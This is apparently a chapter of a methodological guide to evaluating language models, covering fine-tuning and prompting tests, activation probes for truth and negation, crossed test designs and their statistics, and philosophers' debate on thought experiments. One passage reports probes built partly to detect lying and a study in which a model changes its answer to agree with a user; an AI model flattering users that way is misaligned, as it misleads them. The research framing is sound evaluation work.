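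When the models received the grids as text, some produced correct grids about as often as people did. But their rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did, and often relied on superficial patterns that happened to work. When the models received the grids as images, they produced far fewer correct grids, yet many of their rules were still right. They had often identified the concept but failed to apply it. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore have overestimated their grasp of the concepts with text and underestimated it with images.

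In a theft test, a model might call the toaster story innocent because "guests often borrow things", which suggests that it misread the facts. If its reason is "she did it openly", that suggests it relied on secrecy as a sign of theft. The reasons for correct answers should be read too, because they can also be bad, as when a model calls the story theft because the guest "looked pleased with herself". A stated reason is only evidence of how the model reached its answer, because it may have played no part in it.

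### Brief practice on odd items

If unfamiliarity is the problem, a little practice should help. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a test based on this idea in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They took models that did well on an ordinary test and badly on a harder "challenge" version, and trained them a little more on a small number of challenge items. (Such additional training is called fine-tuning.) They then measured accuracy on both tests again, with three possible outcomes:

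- The gap closes, and accuracy on the ordinary test holds up. The model could learn to handle the challenge items easily, so the original training data probably lacked such examples.
- Accuracy on both tests stays about the same. The model has a weakness that a little practice can't fix.
- Accuracy on the ordinary test falls. The two tests probably differ in some other way, for instance in how often each answer is correct, and the model has adapted to the challenge test at the expense of the ordinary one.

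They found all three outcomes with models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. A little practice nearly closed the gap for items whose second sentence had an irrelevant phrase added, such as "and true is true" or a similar phrase with a negation. It helped little on items with spelling mistakes or greatly lengthened sentences. Practice on items that required reasoning about numbers improved accuracy on those items but lowered it on ordinary ones. The failures on challenge items therefore had different causes, which couldn't be identified from the scores before practice. These models were small by today's standards, and a modern model may learn much more from a few examples.

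Many builders can't fine-tune a commercial model, but they can put worked examples in the prompt. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked additions in the base it had to use. This narrowed the gap with base 10, but accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 remained substantially lower, and the improvement levelled off towards 16 examples. A single example lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because those bases use letters as digits, so a builder who tried only one might have wrongly concluded that examples don't help.

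In one of the alphabet studies, Lewis and Mitchell also had people solve an easy practice problem and then showed them the solution, while the main prompt for the models included no practice. They also tried a prompt closer to the human instructions, with a worked example in an altered alphabet, but the models did worse with it. The unequal practice therefore probably doesn't explain why people did better than the models, at least in that study.

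### When practice teaches the concept

Practice can also supply the knowledge the test is meant to measure. If the builder lets the model practise on the toaster story and others like it, accuracy on decorrelated stories may rise because the model has adapted to strange stories, or because it has just learned that stealth doesn't matter. Either would look like the first outcome in the list by Liu, Schwartz and Smith. The model could even learn to answer the opposite of what the signs suggest. It would then start to get ordinary burglaries wrong, and the builder would see the third outcome.

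There is some evidence that examples can draw out an ability the model already has. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) argues that they do this by strengthening an existing mechanism. In one experiment, two models needed only two examples to solve most analogies in the normal alphabet in which the last letter moves forward by one. Analogies in which the first letter moves back by one stayed harder. After two examples, a Gemma model found the changed letter only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. The examples had made the format clear, but that wasn't enough for the model to produce the previous letter reliably. With theft, it would be risky to assume that examples only draw out an existing ability, because two well-chosen stories can teach a model that masks are irrelevant.

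The safer choice is to practise on odd stories in which the definition and the usual signs agree, such as the one about the masked man who steals the left shoe from every pair, or one about a guest who borrows her hosts' forty garden gnomes with permission and returns them all. A model that relies on masks and darkness can answer both correctly without changing its method. If its accuracy on the decorrelated stories then rises, unfamiliarity was probably part of the problem. The builder should compare this rise with the rise after practice on the same number of ordinary stories, since any practice can teach a model the answer format.

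If accuracy doesn't rise, oddness may still matter, because a story about forty gnomes is odd in a different way from a story about an open theft at lunch. Practice on congruent stories might even strengthen the model's reliance on the signs, since the signs always gave the right answer. The model could instead practise on odd stories without any of the signs, half of them thefts and half not, but these would again be decorrelated stories and would teach the definition.

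A builder who has to use decorrelated stories for practice can at least make them different from those in the test. The practice stories might all depend on who owned the property, like the one about the masked man and his own television, while the test stories depend on consent. A model that learned only to check for ownership would improve little on the test. If it improved more than that, it might have already known the consent condition and needed a reminder to look past the signs, or it might have learned from the practice to distrust masks in general. Comparing results after two, four and eight practice stories may help to distinguish these explanations, since a large gain after only two is less likely to come from new learning, though a model could learn a simple rule about masks from very few stories.

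## When the test is run on a probe of internal activations

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises them layer by layer before it produces an answer. A test builder who has access to these numbers, as anyone does with an open model, can look for the concept there instead of relying on the model's answers. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether a story describes a theft, from the activations alone. A linear probe calculates

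score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at one layer (often those of the last token), w is an equally long list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until thefts mostly get positive scores and other stories negative ones.

Suppose a probe trained on ordinary burglaries and ordinary visits gets 98% of such stories right but only 60% of the decorrelated ones. There are three possible causes:

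- The probe learned the usual sign. The activations may carry information about both theft and masks, and either would have worked in training.
- The model doesn't represent the definition, so the activations contain nothing better than the signs for a probe to find.
- The strange stories produce activations unlike those in the training set. The model may represent the theft, but in a form that the probe's weights don't fit.

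Training can make it impossible to tell whether a probe learned the definition or the sign. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, makes the general argument. If every theft in the training set has a mask and no innocent story does, the labels "theft" and "mask" are identical, so training a theft probe and training a mask probe are the same calculation. Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, another name for the ranking measure AUC (0.5 is guessing). On decorrelated stories the two labels are opposites, so

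AUROC for theft = 1 − AUROC for masks

A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for theft has an AUROC of 0.9 for masks. The low figure doesn't show that the activations lack information about theft.

Unfamiliar activations can produce a different pattern. Suppose thefts score about +1.5 and other stories about −1.5, and strangeness lowers every score by 2. Strange thefts then score about −0.5 and strange non-thefts about −3.5. The probe labels everything "not theft" and its accuracy falls to 50%, but thefts still rank above non-thefts, so AUROC hardly changes. Builders should therefore report both accuracy and AUROC. A uniform shift can't bring AUROC below 0.5, though an uneven change in the activations could.

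### Truth against likelihood

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in the case of truth, partly because a reliable truth probe could help detect lying. A statement is true if it matches the facts. The usual signs of truth are that a statement sounds plausible and that a language model gives its words a high probability.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared truth with likelihood in LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements about which city is in which country and what Spanish words mean. In the 70-billion-parameter model, truth correlated with log-probability at 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the translations. Adding "not" reversed the relationship, to −0.63 and −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns the highest probability of any country to "France", which makes the statement false. Negated statements are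 therefore good items for separating truth from likelihood, and they are much less strange than the toaster story.

Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe on likelihood alone, using 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that each ended in either a LLaMA model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. This probe separated true from false translations well, but it did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability conflicted. Training a truth probe on the city statements together with their negations improved its results on other datasets. Likelihood alone can't explain how the better truth probes worked. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because the statements were all uncontroversial, the probes might have tracked something close to truth, such as what people commonly believe.

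They also shifted the activations in the direction that raises a probe's score, to see whether the model would then treat false translations as true. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch), one direction learned from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, while the corresponding likelihood direction still scored 0.70. Nearly all the likely translations were true, so this experiment could hardly distinguish truth from likelihood. The intervention would be more informative on statements whose truth is not correlated with their likelihood.

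### Failures on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an existing truth probe, a small neural network, for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They trained it on affirmative statements about several topics and tested it on negated ones. They then repeated the test after adding negated statements about a different topic to the training set. The ranges cover three layers of the model:

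| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Five of the six probes trained without negated statements scored lower, as they would if "not" had no effect on their output. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in statements like those in the training set.

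The added negations helped only a little, perhaps because there were so few of them. When the test was on scientific facts, the training set had 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones. Ignoring "not" would cause a probe to get only about 3% of its training statements wrong.

Later studies disagree about whether the fault lies with the probe or the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and counted a probe as successful on a topic if its AUROC on the negated versions exceeded 0.5. The probes met this lenient standard on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Four kinds of probe gave similar results with the stronger models, so Bao and colleagues argue that the inconsistency lies in the weaker models.

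The choice of layer also matters, and a builder who probes only one could easily reach the wrong conclusion about a model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on affirmative city statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that they were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, then did well from the middle layers on. Bao and colleagues probed the 8-billion-parameter models at layers 12 and 13, close to this transition, so some of the failures they attribute to those models may come from the choice of layer.

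### Familiar fictions and invented names

Negation leaves the names in a statement as familiar as before. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied familiarity itself. They collected statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Each topic had roughly 2,500 to 3,000 true statements and about as many false ones. They added two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false of the real world:

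- Fictional statements use names that a model has probably seen in training, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." There were between 700 and 2,448 per topic.
- Synthetic statements use names that a program invented, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." There were between 2,000 and 5,894 per topic. Some names imitated the letter patterns of real names and others those of fictional ones, so that unusual spelling alone wouldn't explain a difference.

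Token probabilities confirmed the difference in familiarity. For the city statements, Llama-3.3-70B gave the tokens in the names an average probability of 0.25 in true statements, 0.18 in fictional ones and 0.02 in synthetic ones.

Dies and colleagues tested 21 open models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured whether treating the strange statements as true disturbed judgements about statements that really are true. They did not measure accuracy on the strange statements themselves. In one version, they trained a probe to separate true statements from all the others, then relabelled one strange group as true and retrained it. They counted a "retraction" whenever the new probe rejected a true statement that the old one had accepted. In the other, they put 100 statements from the strange group into a prompt and asked the model whether a true statement was true, false or neither.

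Familiarity greatly affected the models' answers. For cities, the median retraction rates were 51% and 53% with the two synthetic groups and 27% with the fictional one. For definitions, they were 49% and 67% with the synthetic groups and 34% with the fictional one. The pattern was weaker for medicines.

The probes changed far less. Across all 21 models, these percentages of the true test statements became retractions:

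| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, imitating real names | 0.7% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Synthetic, imitating fictional names | 0.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Fictional | 2.1% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Random noise | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The noise consisted of random numbers with the same average and spread as real activations. For cities, the familiar fictions were more disruptive than the invented names, whereas the prompts had shown the opposite. For medicines, the invented names were about as disruptive as noise, and for definitions, all four groups had similar effects. The probe results are weak evidence that familiarity matters, although Dies and colleagues consider them qualitatively aligned with the prompt results. The groups also differed in size, which could affect such small percentages. Perhaps a hundred meaningless sentences in a prompt change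 how a model interprets the question but not how it represents a city such as Paris.

Dies and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler probe, which uses the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. Relabelling noise as true caused retractions for 32% of the true statements about cities, 49% of those about medicines and 73% of the definitions. The models and statements were the same as before, so they attribute this instability to the probe. A large drop in a probe's accuracy can therefore come entirely from the way the probe works.

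### Confident labels for statements with no truth value

A probe can be highly confident about an input that is outside its range. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models with the same kinds of statements, except the fictional ones. They added a statistical procedure to three probes designed to separate true from false, which let the probes answer "neither" when the evidence was unclear. The probes still frequently labelled statements about invented cities and medicines as true or false with high confidence.

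A linear probe's score measures how far an activation lies on one side of a boundary, not whether it resembles anything in the training set. So an activation far from every training example can still get an extreme score. If a theft probe gives the toaster story a score of −6, that doesn't mean the story contains strong evidence of innocence.

Probes trained on examples of all three classes did much better. But every "neither" example contained invented names, so Jayabahu's argument applies here too. These probes may have learned to detect unfamiliar names instead of missing truth values. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the synthetic statements need further validation as examples of things a model doesn't know. One check would be to put the same invented names in a short story that says where Norminsk is. The names would be just as unfamiliar, but a statement about the city's location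 would be true or false within the story.

### Telling the causes apart

If only one of the three causes were at work, a builder would expect these results:

| Cause of the drop | Probe on odd congruent items | Probe on new decorrelated items after varied training | Model's own answers to decorrelated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe learned the usual sign | accurate | accurate | correct |
| The model doesn't represent the definition | accurate | inaccurate | wrong |
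| The activations are unfamiliar | inaccurate | accurate | correct |

**Odd congruent items.** A probe that correctly classifies the story about the thief who steals left shoes evidently works on some strange items. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used a similar control. It trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using plausible examples, then tested them on implausible ones, in which the verbs didn't suit the words around them. Accuracy fell only slightly. Implausible content is therefore unlikely to explain a large drop elsewhere, but other kinds of strangeness could.

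A probe should be checked on each model and format it is used with. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain statements to chat conversations. It checked the probe on familiar statements in chat format and got an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. But *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a similar probe can perform poorly in chats. Even a perfect result on this check wouldn't show that the probe measures truth instead of likelihood, because the two usually coincide on familiar statements.

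The builder can also use perplexity or human ratings to divide the decorrelated items into more and less familiar ones. If the probe does just as badly on the familiar items, unfamiliarity probably isn't the main cause. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that negation hardly changed the average perplexity of simple statements for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This makes unfamiliar text a less likely explanation for the negation failures that Poulis and colleagues found in the same model's early layers. It may not apply to Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they tested a different model. Perplexity can also miss relevant changes. Translating the statements into French and Spanish didn't measurably raise perplexity, yet the probes did much worse on the translations.

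If a new probe trained on some decorrelated items succeeds on others, the activations contain information that the first probe failed to use. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and fiction. The probes transferred well between these kinds but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all five kinds and on these changed answers did well on all of them. Failure to transfer therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a general representation of truth.

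For theft, the builder could use the same split as for practice stories, training the probe on ownership and testing it on consent. If the probe succeeded, the model would be likely to represent the definition, but it might not use that information when it answers. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along the general truth direction, the model's performance became slightly worse. If the probe failed, the result would also be ambiguous, because the builder may have chosen the wrong layer or used too few examples.

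A probe might also learn the task from its training examples alone. Bao and colleagues tested for this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes for the truth of statements about animals then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. This rules out the probes having created the distinction themselves, but they could still have relied on a usual sign the model had learned in training.

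Training a probe on oddly worded statements can't remove every effect of the odd wording. Haller and colleagues altered statements with typos, stray punctuation and the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, then trained and tested probes on the altered versions. On a set of simple statements, AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose, so a mismatch between training and test items can't fully explain the drop. The strange wording had made true and false statements harder to separate in the activations. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle, but a model might also know a fact and fail to recognise it among the typos. Negation caused no such loss when the training data included negated statements, which suggests that the earlier failures on negation came from the probes.

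Training a new probe for each condition has a drawback too. Jayabahu shows that it can create differences between conditions that disappear when a single probe scores them all. The builder should report results for both the original probe and the retrained ones.

If the model judges the decorrelated stories correctly but the probe doesn't, the model probably knows the definition. The verdict may form in a later layer than the one probed, as Poulis and colleagues found for statements that require arithmetic or counting. A reasoning model may not reach a verdict until it has written several paragraphs, so a probe at the end of the story could be too early.

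Even if the model's answers are also wrong, its activations may still contain the right information. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked models to choose between true, false and neither, the models tended to overuse one option, which for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct was "false". In Haller and colleagues' experiment with typos and altered word order, the model's own true-or-false judgements deteriorated faster than the probes did.

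Comparing the model's answers with the probe's results is fair only if the model receives the same prompt in both cases. Poulis and colleagues found that telling a model to assess whether a statement was correct changed the direction in its activations that separated true statements from false ones. A builder who asks "Is this theft?" to get an answer should include that question when recording activations for the probe.

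## Splitting the error gap and deciding what it shows

A test that compares ordinary burglaries with bizarre open thefts changes two things at once. The open thefts are odd, and their signs point to the wrong answer. To tell the two effects apart, a test builder also needs odd stories in which the signs are right and plain stories in which they are wrong. That makes four groups, or cells. The earlier examples supply a story for each, and the percentages are invented accuracies for a model that judged 200 stories per cell, half of them thefts:

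| | Plain | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 96% (a masked man steals a family's television at night) | 84% (a masked man steals the left shoe from every pair) |
| Decorrelated | 80% (Dana keeps the company's monitor) | 66% (a lunch guest openly keeps her hosts' toaster) |

Human ratings and perplexity determine which stories count as odd. Both measures should be about equal across the two odd cells and as close as possible across the two plain ones.

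### Two ways to divide 30 points

A builder with only the first and last of these cells would compare 96% with 66% and might attribute the whole 30-point gap to the model's reliance on the usual signs. With the other two cells, the builder can split that gap. Making the congruent stories odd lowers the score by 12 points (96 to 84), and then setting the signs against the definition lowers it by another 18 (84 to 66). In the other order, the conflict lowers the score by 16 points (96 to 80) and the oddness lowers it by another 14 (80 to 66).

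The 12 and the 14 both estimate the oddness effect, which is the accuracy lost when items become odd but the relation between the definition and the signs stays the same. The 18 and the 16 both estimate the conflict effect, which is the accuracy lost when the definition and the signs disagree but oddness stays the same.

The 18 comes from the safer comparison, the one between the odd cells. These are easier to match because an author can make a congruent story as strange as necessary. A plain decorrelated story is rarely quite as ordinary as a plain congruent one, so the 16 may include a small effect of oddness.

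With 200 stories in each cell, the standard error of the 18 points is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.042

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, so the conflict effect on odd stories could plausibly be from 10 to 26 points. Averaging the two estimates of the conflict effect uses all 800 stories and gives 17 points, with a margin of about 5. The average is more precise, but it includes the plain stories, which are less well matched.

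### Points and log-odds

Oddness lowers accuracy by 12 points on congruent stories (from 96% to 84%) and by 14 points on decorrelated ones (from 80% to 66%), so it seems to do slightly more harm when the signs mislead. In log-odds, however, the drop is larger on congruent stories. The odds of a correct answer fall from 24 to 5.25 on those stories, a drop of 1.52 in natural log-odds, compared with a fall from 4 to 1.94 on decorrelated stories, a drop of only 0.72. Errors quadruple on congruent stories, from 8 to 32, while on decorrelated stories they rise from 40 to 68.

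A logistic regression reproduces the four cells exactly:

log-odds of a correct answer = 3.18 − 1.52 × odd − 1.79 × decorrelated + 0.80 × odd × decorrelated

Here "odd" and "decorrelated" are each 1 if the description fits the story and 0 if it doesn't. For the toaster story both are 1, and the sum is 0.67, which corresponds to 66%. The last term, the interaction, is how much less oddness hurts performance on decorrelated stories than on congruent ones.

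Both scales are valid. Points suit a builder who wants to know how many extra errors to expect, and log-odds suit one who thinks of each answer as depending on the model's ability relative to the story's difficulty. In this example, the data don't show an interaction on either scale. The estimate is 2 points with a margin of about 10, or 0.80 log-odds with a margin of 0.92. A regression without the interaction term would predict 94%, 86%, 82% and 64%, which is within about two points of every cell. Reducing the margin on the interaction to 4 points would take more than 1,300 stories per cell, and few authors could write that many believable stories about open theft.

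Subtracting one effect from the other can also mislead, because oddness doesn't always lower accuracy. Suppose a model relies only on the signs, so it gets every plain congruent story right and every plain decorrelated one wrong. If oddness makes it guess on a third of the odd stories, it will score about 83% on the congruent ones and 17% on the decorrelated ones. Oddness has raised its score on the decorrelated stories and shrunk the conflict effect from 100 points to about 67, although the model still doesn't use the definition.

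A builder can correct for this by assuming that every error on a congruent story is an unlucky guess between "yes" and "no". The model in the main example would then guess on 8% of plain stories and 32% of odd ones, twice its error rates. Dividing the conflict effect by the share of stories it doesn't guess on gives 16/92, or 17%, for plain stories and 18/68, or 26%, for odd ones. On this reading, the model follows the signs more often when a story is odd, perhaps because it falls back on them when it is unsure what happened. The assumption about guessing is strong, so the builder should present these figures as one interpretation.

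### Predicting difficulty from an item's features

Labelling stories as either plain or odd throws away information, since some are much odder than others. The builder can put measured features into the regression instead, such as average surprisal, length and rated plausibility. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, did something similar for the 14,042 questions in MMLU, using the answers of 1,000 open models. They first estimated how hard each question was with an item response model:

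P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is a model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. They then tried to predict b from nine features of the question's text, including word rarity, the share of tokens that belong to names, and the distance between grammatically related words.

The nine features explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. Noise in the difficulty estimates can't be the reason, because the estimates that Paquin and Jain calculated from two separate groups of 500 models correlated at 0.99. A neural network given the whole question and its answer options predicted about 13% of the variation, and the subject name alone predicted slightly more.

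None of the nine features measures how strange a situation is, so a theft test might give a higher figure. But surprisal and length probably won't explain most of the differences between stories, so the regression needs a separate term for each story's own difficulty. The builder can estimate that term only with several answers per story, from different wordings or different models.

Paquin and Jain also found that a feature's effect can depend on the kind of question. Questions with a higher share of names were harder in science and mathematics, but names made no difference in other subjects. This was the only one of nine such contrasts to survive all their statistical corrections, so such differences may be uncommon, but the effect of oddness could also vary with the kind of question. A builder who measures how many errors oddness causes on congruent stories and subtracts that from the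 errors on decorrelated ones is assuming that oddness causes as many errors on both.

Paquin and Jain's treatment of sample size matters even more for a small test. Questions within a subject share sources and formats, so they treat the 57 subjects as the independent units and put the effective sample size closer to 57 than to 14,042. Theft stories have the same problem if an author invents 20 plots for each cell and writes ten variations of each. If answers to stories with the same plot correlate at 0.2, the margin of error on the 18-point conflict effect grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1.67, from 8 points to 14. The effect could then be as small as 4 points.

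### What the model knows and how reliably it applies it

Whether the 12 to 14 points for oddness should count against the model depends on what the builder wants to claim. The claim could be about knowledge, such as that the model doesn't know what theft is, or about how reliably the model applies what it knows, such as that it misjudges a third of strange cases in which the signs mislead.

The oddness effect is construct-irrelevant for the claim about knowledge, so the builder should set it aside. The remaining conflict effect of 16 to 18 points is evidence that the signs sometimes override the definition in the model's answers, but not that the model lacks the definition altogether. A model using only the signs would get hardly any of the plain decorrelated stories right, and this one got 160 out of 200.

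For the claim about reliability, the oddness effect counts in full. An insurer that uses the model to sort theft claims will pay for a wrong verdict whether the cause was a misleading sign or a confusing story. What matters is how often each kind of case turns up. Here are two invented workloads, with the accuracy the model would have on each:

| Workload | Congruent plain | Congruent odd | Decorrelated plain | Decorrelated odd | Expected accuracy |
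|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 94.3% |
| Claims that staff found puzzling | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 77.2% |

The model's average over the test is 81.5%, but this doesn't estimate its accuracy on either workload, because the builder chose equal-sized cells for statistical convenience. If people can choose what the model sees, even an estimate based on the right mix may be too optimistic, because a dishonest claimant who discovers that the model does badly on strange stories will submit them.

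One could argue that some of the oddness effect should count against the model's knowledge too, because knowing what theft is includes recognising it in unfamiliar settings. On this view, someone who recognises theft only in stock burglaries has a poor grasp of the concept. The strength of this argument depends on how well people do. If people lose 3 points on the same odd congruent stories and the model loses 12, the extra 9 points are a weakness of the model that the difficulty of the stories doesn't explain. The weakness could still lie in reading or in keeping track of facts, and the comprehension checks may show which.

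Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects to the habit of reporting benchmark scores as if they were capabilities. Users care about whether the system can do mathematics, not about any particular mathematics benchmark. Kearns suggests that researchers can estimate a capability better by combining many imperfect tests, since their separate faults should tend to average out. Oddness won't average out if every test of definitions uses strange stories for its decorrelated items.

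### A parallel dispute about thought experiments

Philosophers have argued about much the same problem in people. They often test a theory of knowledge or of the good life by inventing a case and asking what we would say about it. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery argues that they should mostly stop. *X-Phi within its proper bounds* (Dixon, 2024) sets out his argument in steps. Surveys show that people's verdicts on most of the cases studied vary with culture, age or sex, or with the order and wording of the cases. Such verdicts are unreliable, and the cases studied are typical of those philosophers use. Philosophers should therefore suspend judgement about any case that hasn't been shown to be an exception.

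The experience machine, which offers a lifetime of simulated pleasure, is one example. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, but most also say they wouldn't unplug if they were already in the machine. This looks more like a preference for keeping their current situation than a judgement about what makes a life good.

Machery isn't sceptical about everyday judgements, so he has to explain why verdicts on philosophers' cases are worse. He blames three "disturbing characteristics". The cases are unusual (we rarely meet or read about anything like them), they separate properties that normally go together, and their incidental details are hard to distinguish from the point at issue. The first two closely match unusual content and the conflict between definition and signs. Machery also thinks philosophers can't avoid them, because rival theories tend to agree about ordinary cases, just as the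 signs and the definition do.

Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, replies that being unusual is no defect. Nobody has encountered an orange elephant, but we can easily judge whether one is running. Machery answers that strangeness matters only if it is "germane" to the judgement, and an elephant's colour has nothing to do with whether it is running. Cappelen then offers a case where colour is germane. A room holds two pink elephants, one orange and one grey, and seven more orange ones walk in. There are now clearly eight orange elephants in the room. Cappelen also sees a paradox in Machery having to be good at recognising unusual situations when those are supposed to be the ones we judge badly.

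The elephants show that an unusual case can be easy. This is consistent with an oddness effect of 12 points, which means only that unusual cases are harder on average. The model in the example still got 168 of the 200 odd congruent stories right. Cappelen says that the argument extends to cases that separate properties that usually occur together, but leaves the details to the reader. An orange elephant does separate being an elephant from being grey, and we still call it an elephant. However, greyness is a weak sign when the animal also has a trunk and tusks, so this is an easier test than the toaster story.

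The idea of germane strangeness is useful even without a good definition. It shows that the crossed design is flawed because two stories can be equally odd overall while only one is odd where it matters. The shoe thief's taste for left shoes doesn't affect whether he is stealing, whereas the toaster story is strange in the behaviour that makes the theft hard to recognise. The 12 points may therefore underestimate how much oddness raises the error rate on decorrelated stories. The builder can write some congruent stories with the strangeness in the deciding fact. For example, a family has agreed by letter that a masked collector may come at night and take all their left shoes, but he takes the right ones and keeps them.

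Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, take a position between the two. Gettier cases describe someone who has a justified, true belief that doesn't seem to be knowledge. In one, Paul's wife Mary Jones is late home, so he calls a hospital and learns that a Mary Jones has been admitted. That patient is a different woman, but his wife happens to be in another hospital. Paul is right that his wife is in hospital, but most people say he doesn't know it.

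This case separates truth and justification from knowledge and relies on an unusual coincidence, but people largely agree about it. In one study, between 70% and 90% of participants gave the standard answer across 23 countries and 16 languages. Hawke and Schoonen explain this by dividing the story into two mundane parts. Paul relied on a record that contained no information about his wife, and his wife was in fact in hospital. Each part is easy to judge, and combining them doesn't change either judgment. They argue that separating properties that usually occur together does not make a case hard to judge if one of the remaining facts is decisive. For instance, we readily deny that someone knows a falsehood, however good their reasons for believing it.

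People agree less on some Gettier cases than on others. In one study, 85% gave the standard answer about the hospital and 63% about a person who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Hawke and Schoonen point out that the two stories differ in more than their details, because the clock is useless as a source of information while the hospital is normally a good one. They also accept that judgement may well fail in more exotic cases, such as those about philosophical zombies.

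Their analysis suggests that a builder could check the toaster story by testing its parts separately. Taking someone's property without permission and keeping it is a mundane idea, and so is being cheerful at lunch. If a model judges both parts correctly but gets the combination wrong, the problem lies in the combination. Their argument carries over to models only in part, because it assumes that people's ordinary judgements are generally sound and that wide agreement is therefore evidence of accuracy. Machery grants that assumption for people, but for a model it is what the test is meant to check. Five models might agree only because they all learned the same sign.

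Machery has answers to both kinds of objection. In *Responses to Herman Cappelen and Jennifer Nado* (2020), he says that even if Cappelen is right about all three characteristics, this would show only that he himself has blamed the wrong features, and some other feature of the cases must be making the judgements unreliable. This is a reasonable defence of his scepticism, because the survey results don't depend on his explanation of them. It would be less useful to a test builder, who can't match stories on a feature that nobody has identified.

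Machery responds in the book to the objection that some cases are harmless. He says his claim concerns the kind of case philosophers use, which tends to cause trouble even if particular cases don't. He compares these cases to a brand of eggs. If some of the eggs carry salmonella, we stop buying the brand even though many are fine. Hawke and Schoonen answer with a Dutch scare over eggs contaminated with an insecticide. Those eggs had serial numbers, so the authorities could publish a list and people could keep eating the rest. A builder who has rated every story and tested people on it can likewise discard the bad items and keep using the other decorrelated stories.

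Some critics say that Machery's argument undermines itself. In a review with the same title as Machery's book, *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Strohminger suggests that the argument's premises may rest on the kind of judgement it tells us to suspend, and Dixon develops this objection at length. A test's answer key has a similar weakness. The author who decided that the toaster story describes a theft was also judging an unusual case, in which properties that usually occur together do not. If such cases make people less reliable, the key will contain the most mistakes in the odd decorrelated cell. If the key is wrong for 2% of odd congruent stories and 6% of odd decorrelated ones, a perfect model would show a conflict effect of 4 points.

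Some items may even have no correct answer for the key to record. *The Reliability of Case Judgments* argues that if verdicts on a case stay unstable whatever we do, there may be no fact about whether the concept applies, in which case people haven't made a mistake. A test that states its definition largely avoids this problem, because the definition's conditions settle the answer.

### Why success counts for more than failure

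A correct answer to the toaster story is less ambiguous than a wrong one, but how much less depends on how easily a model that has only the signs to go by could be right by luck. The table compares a model that knows the definition with one that relies on the signs alone. The accuracies are invented, and the last two columns show how strongly a single answer favours one explanation over the other:

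| Decorrelated item | Accuracy with the definition | Accuracy with the signs alone | A correct answer favours the definition by | A wrong answer favours the signs by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Odd | 70% | 5% | 14 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Odd, with frequent guessing | 70% | 20% | 3.5 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

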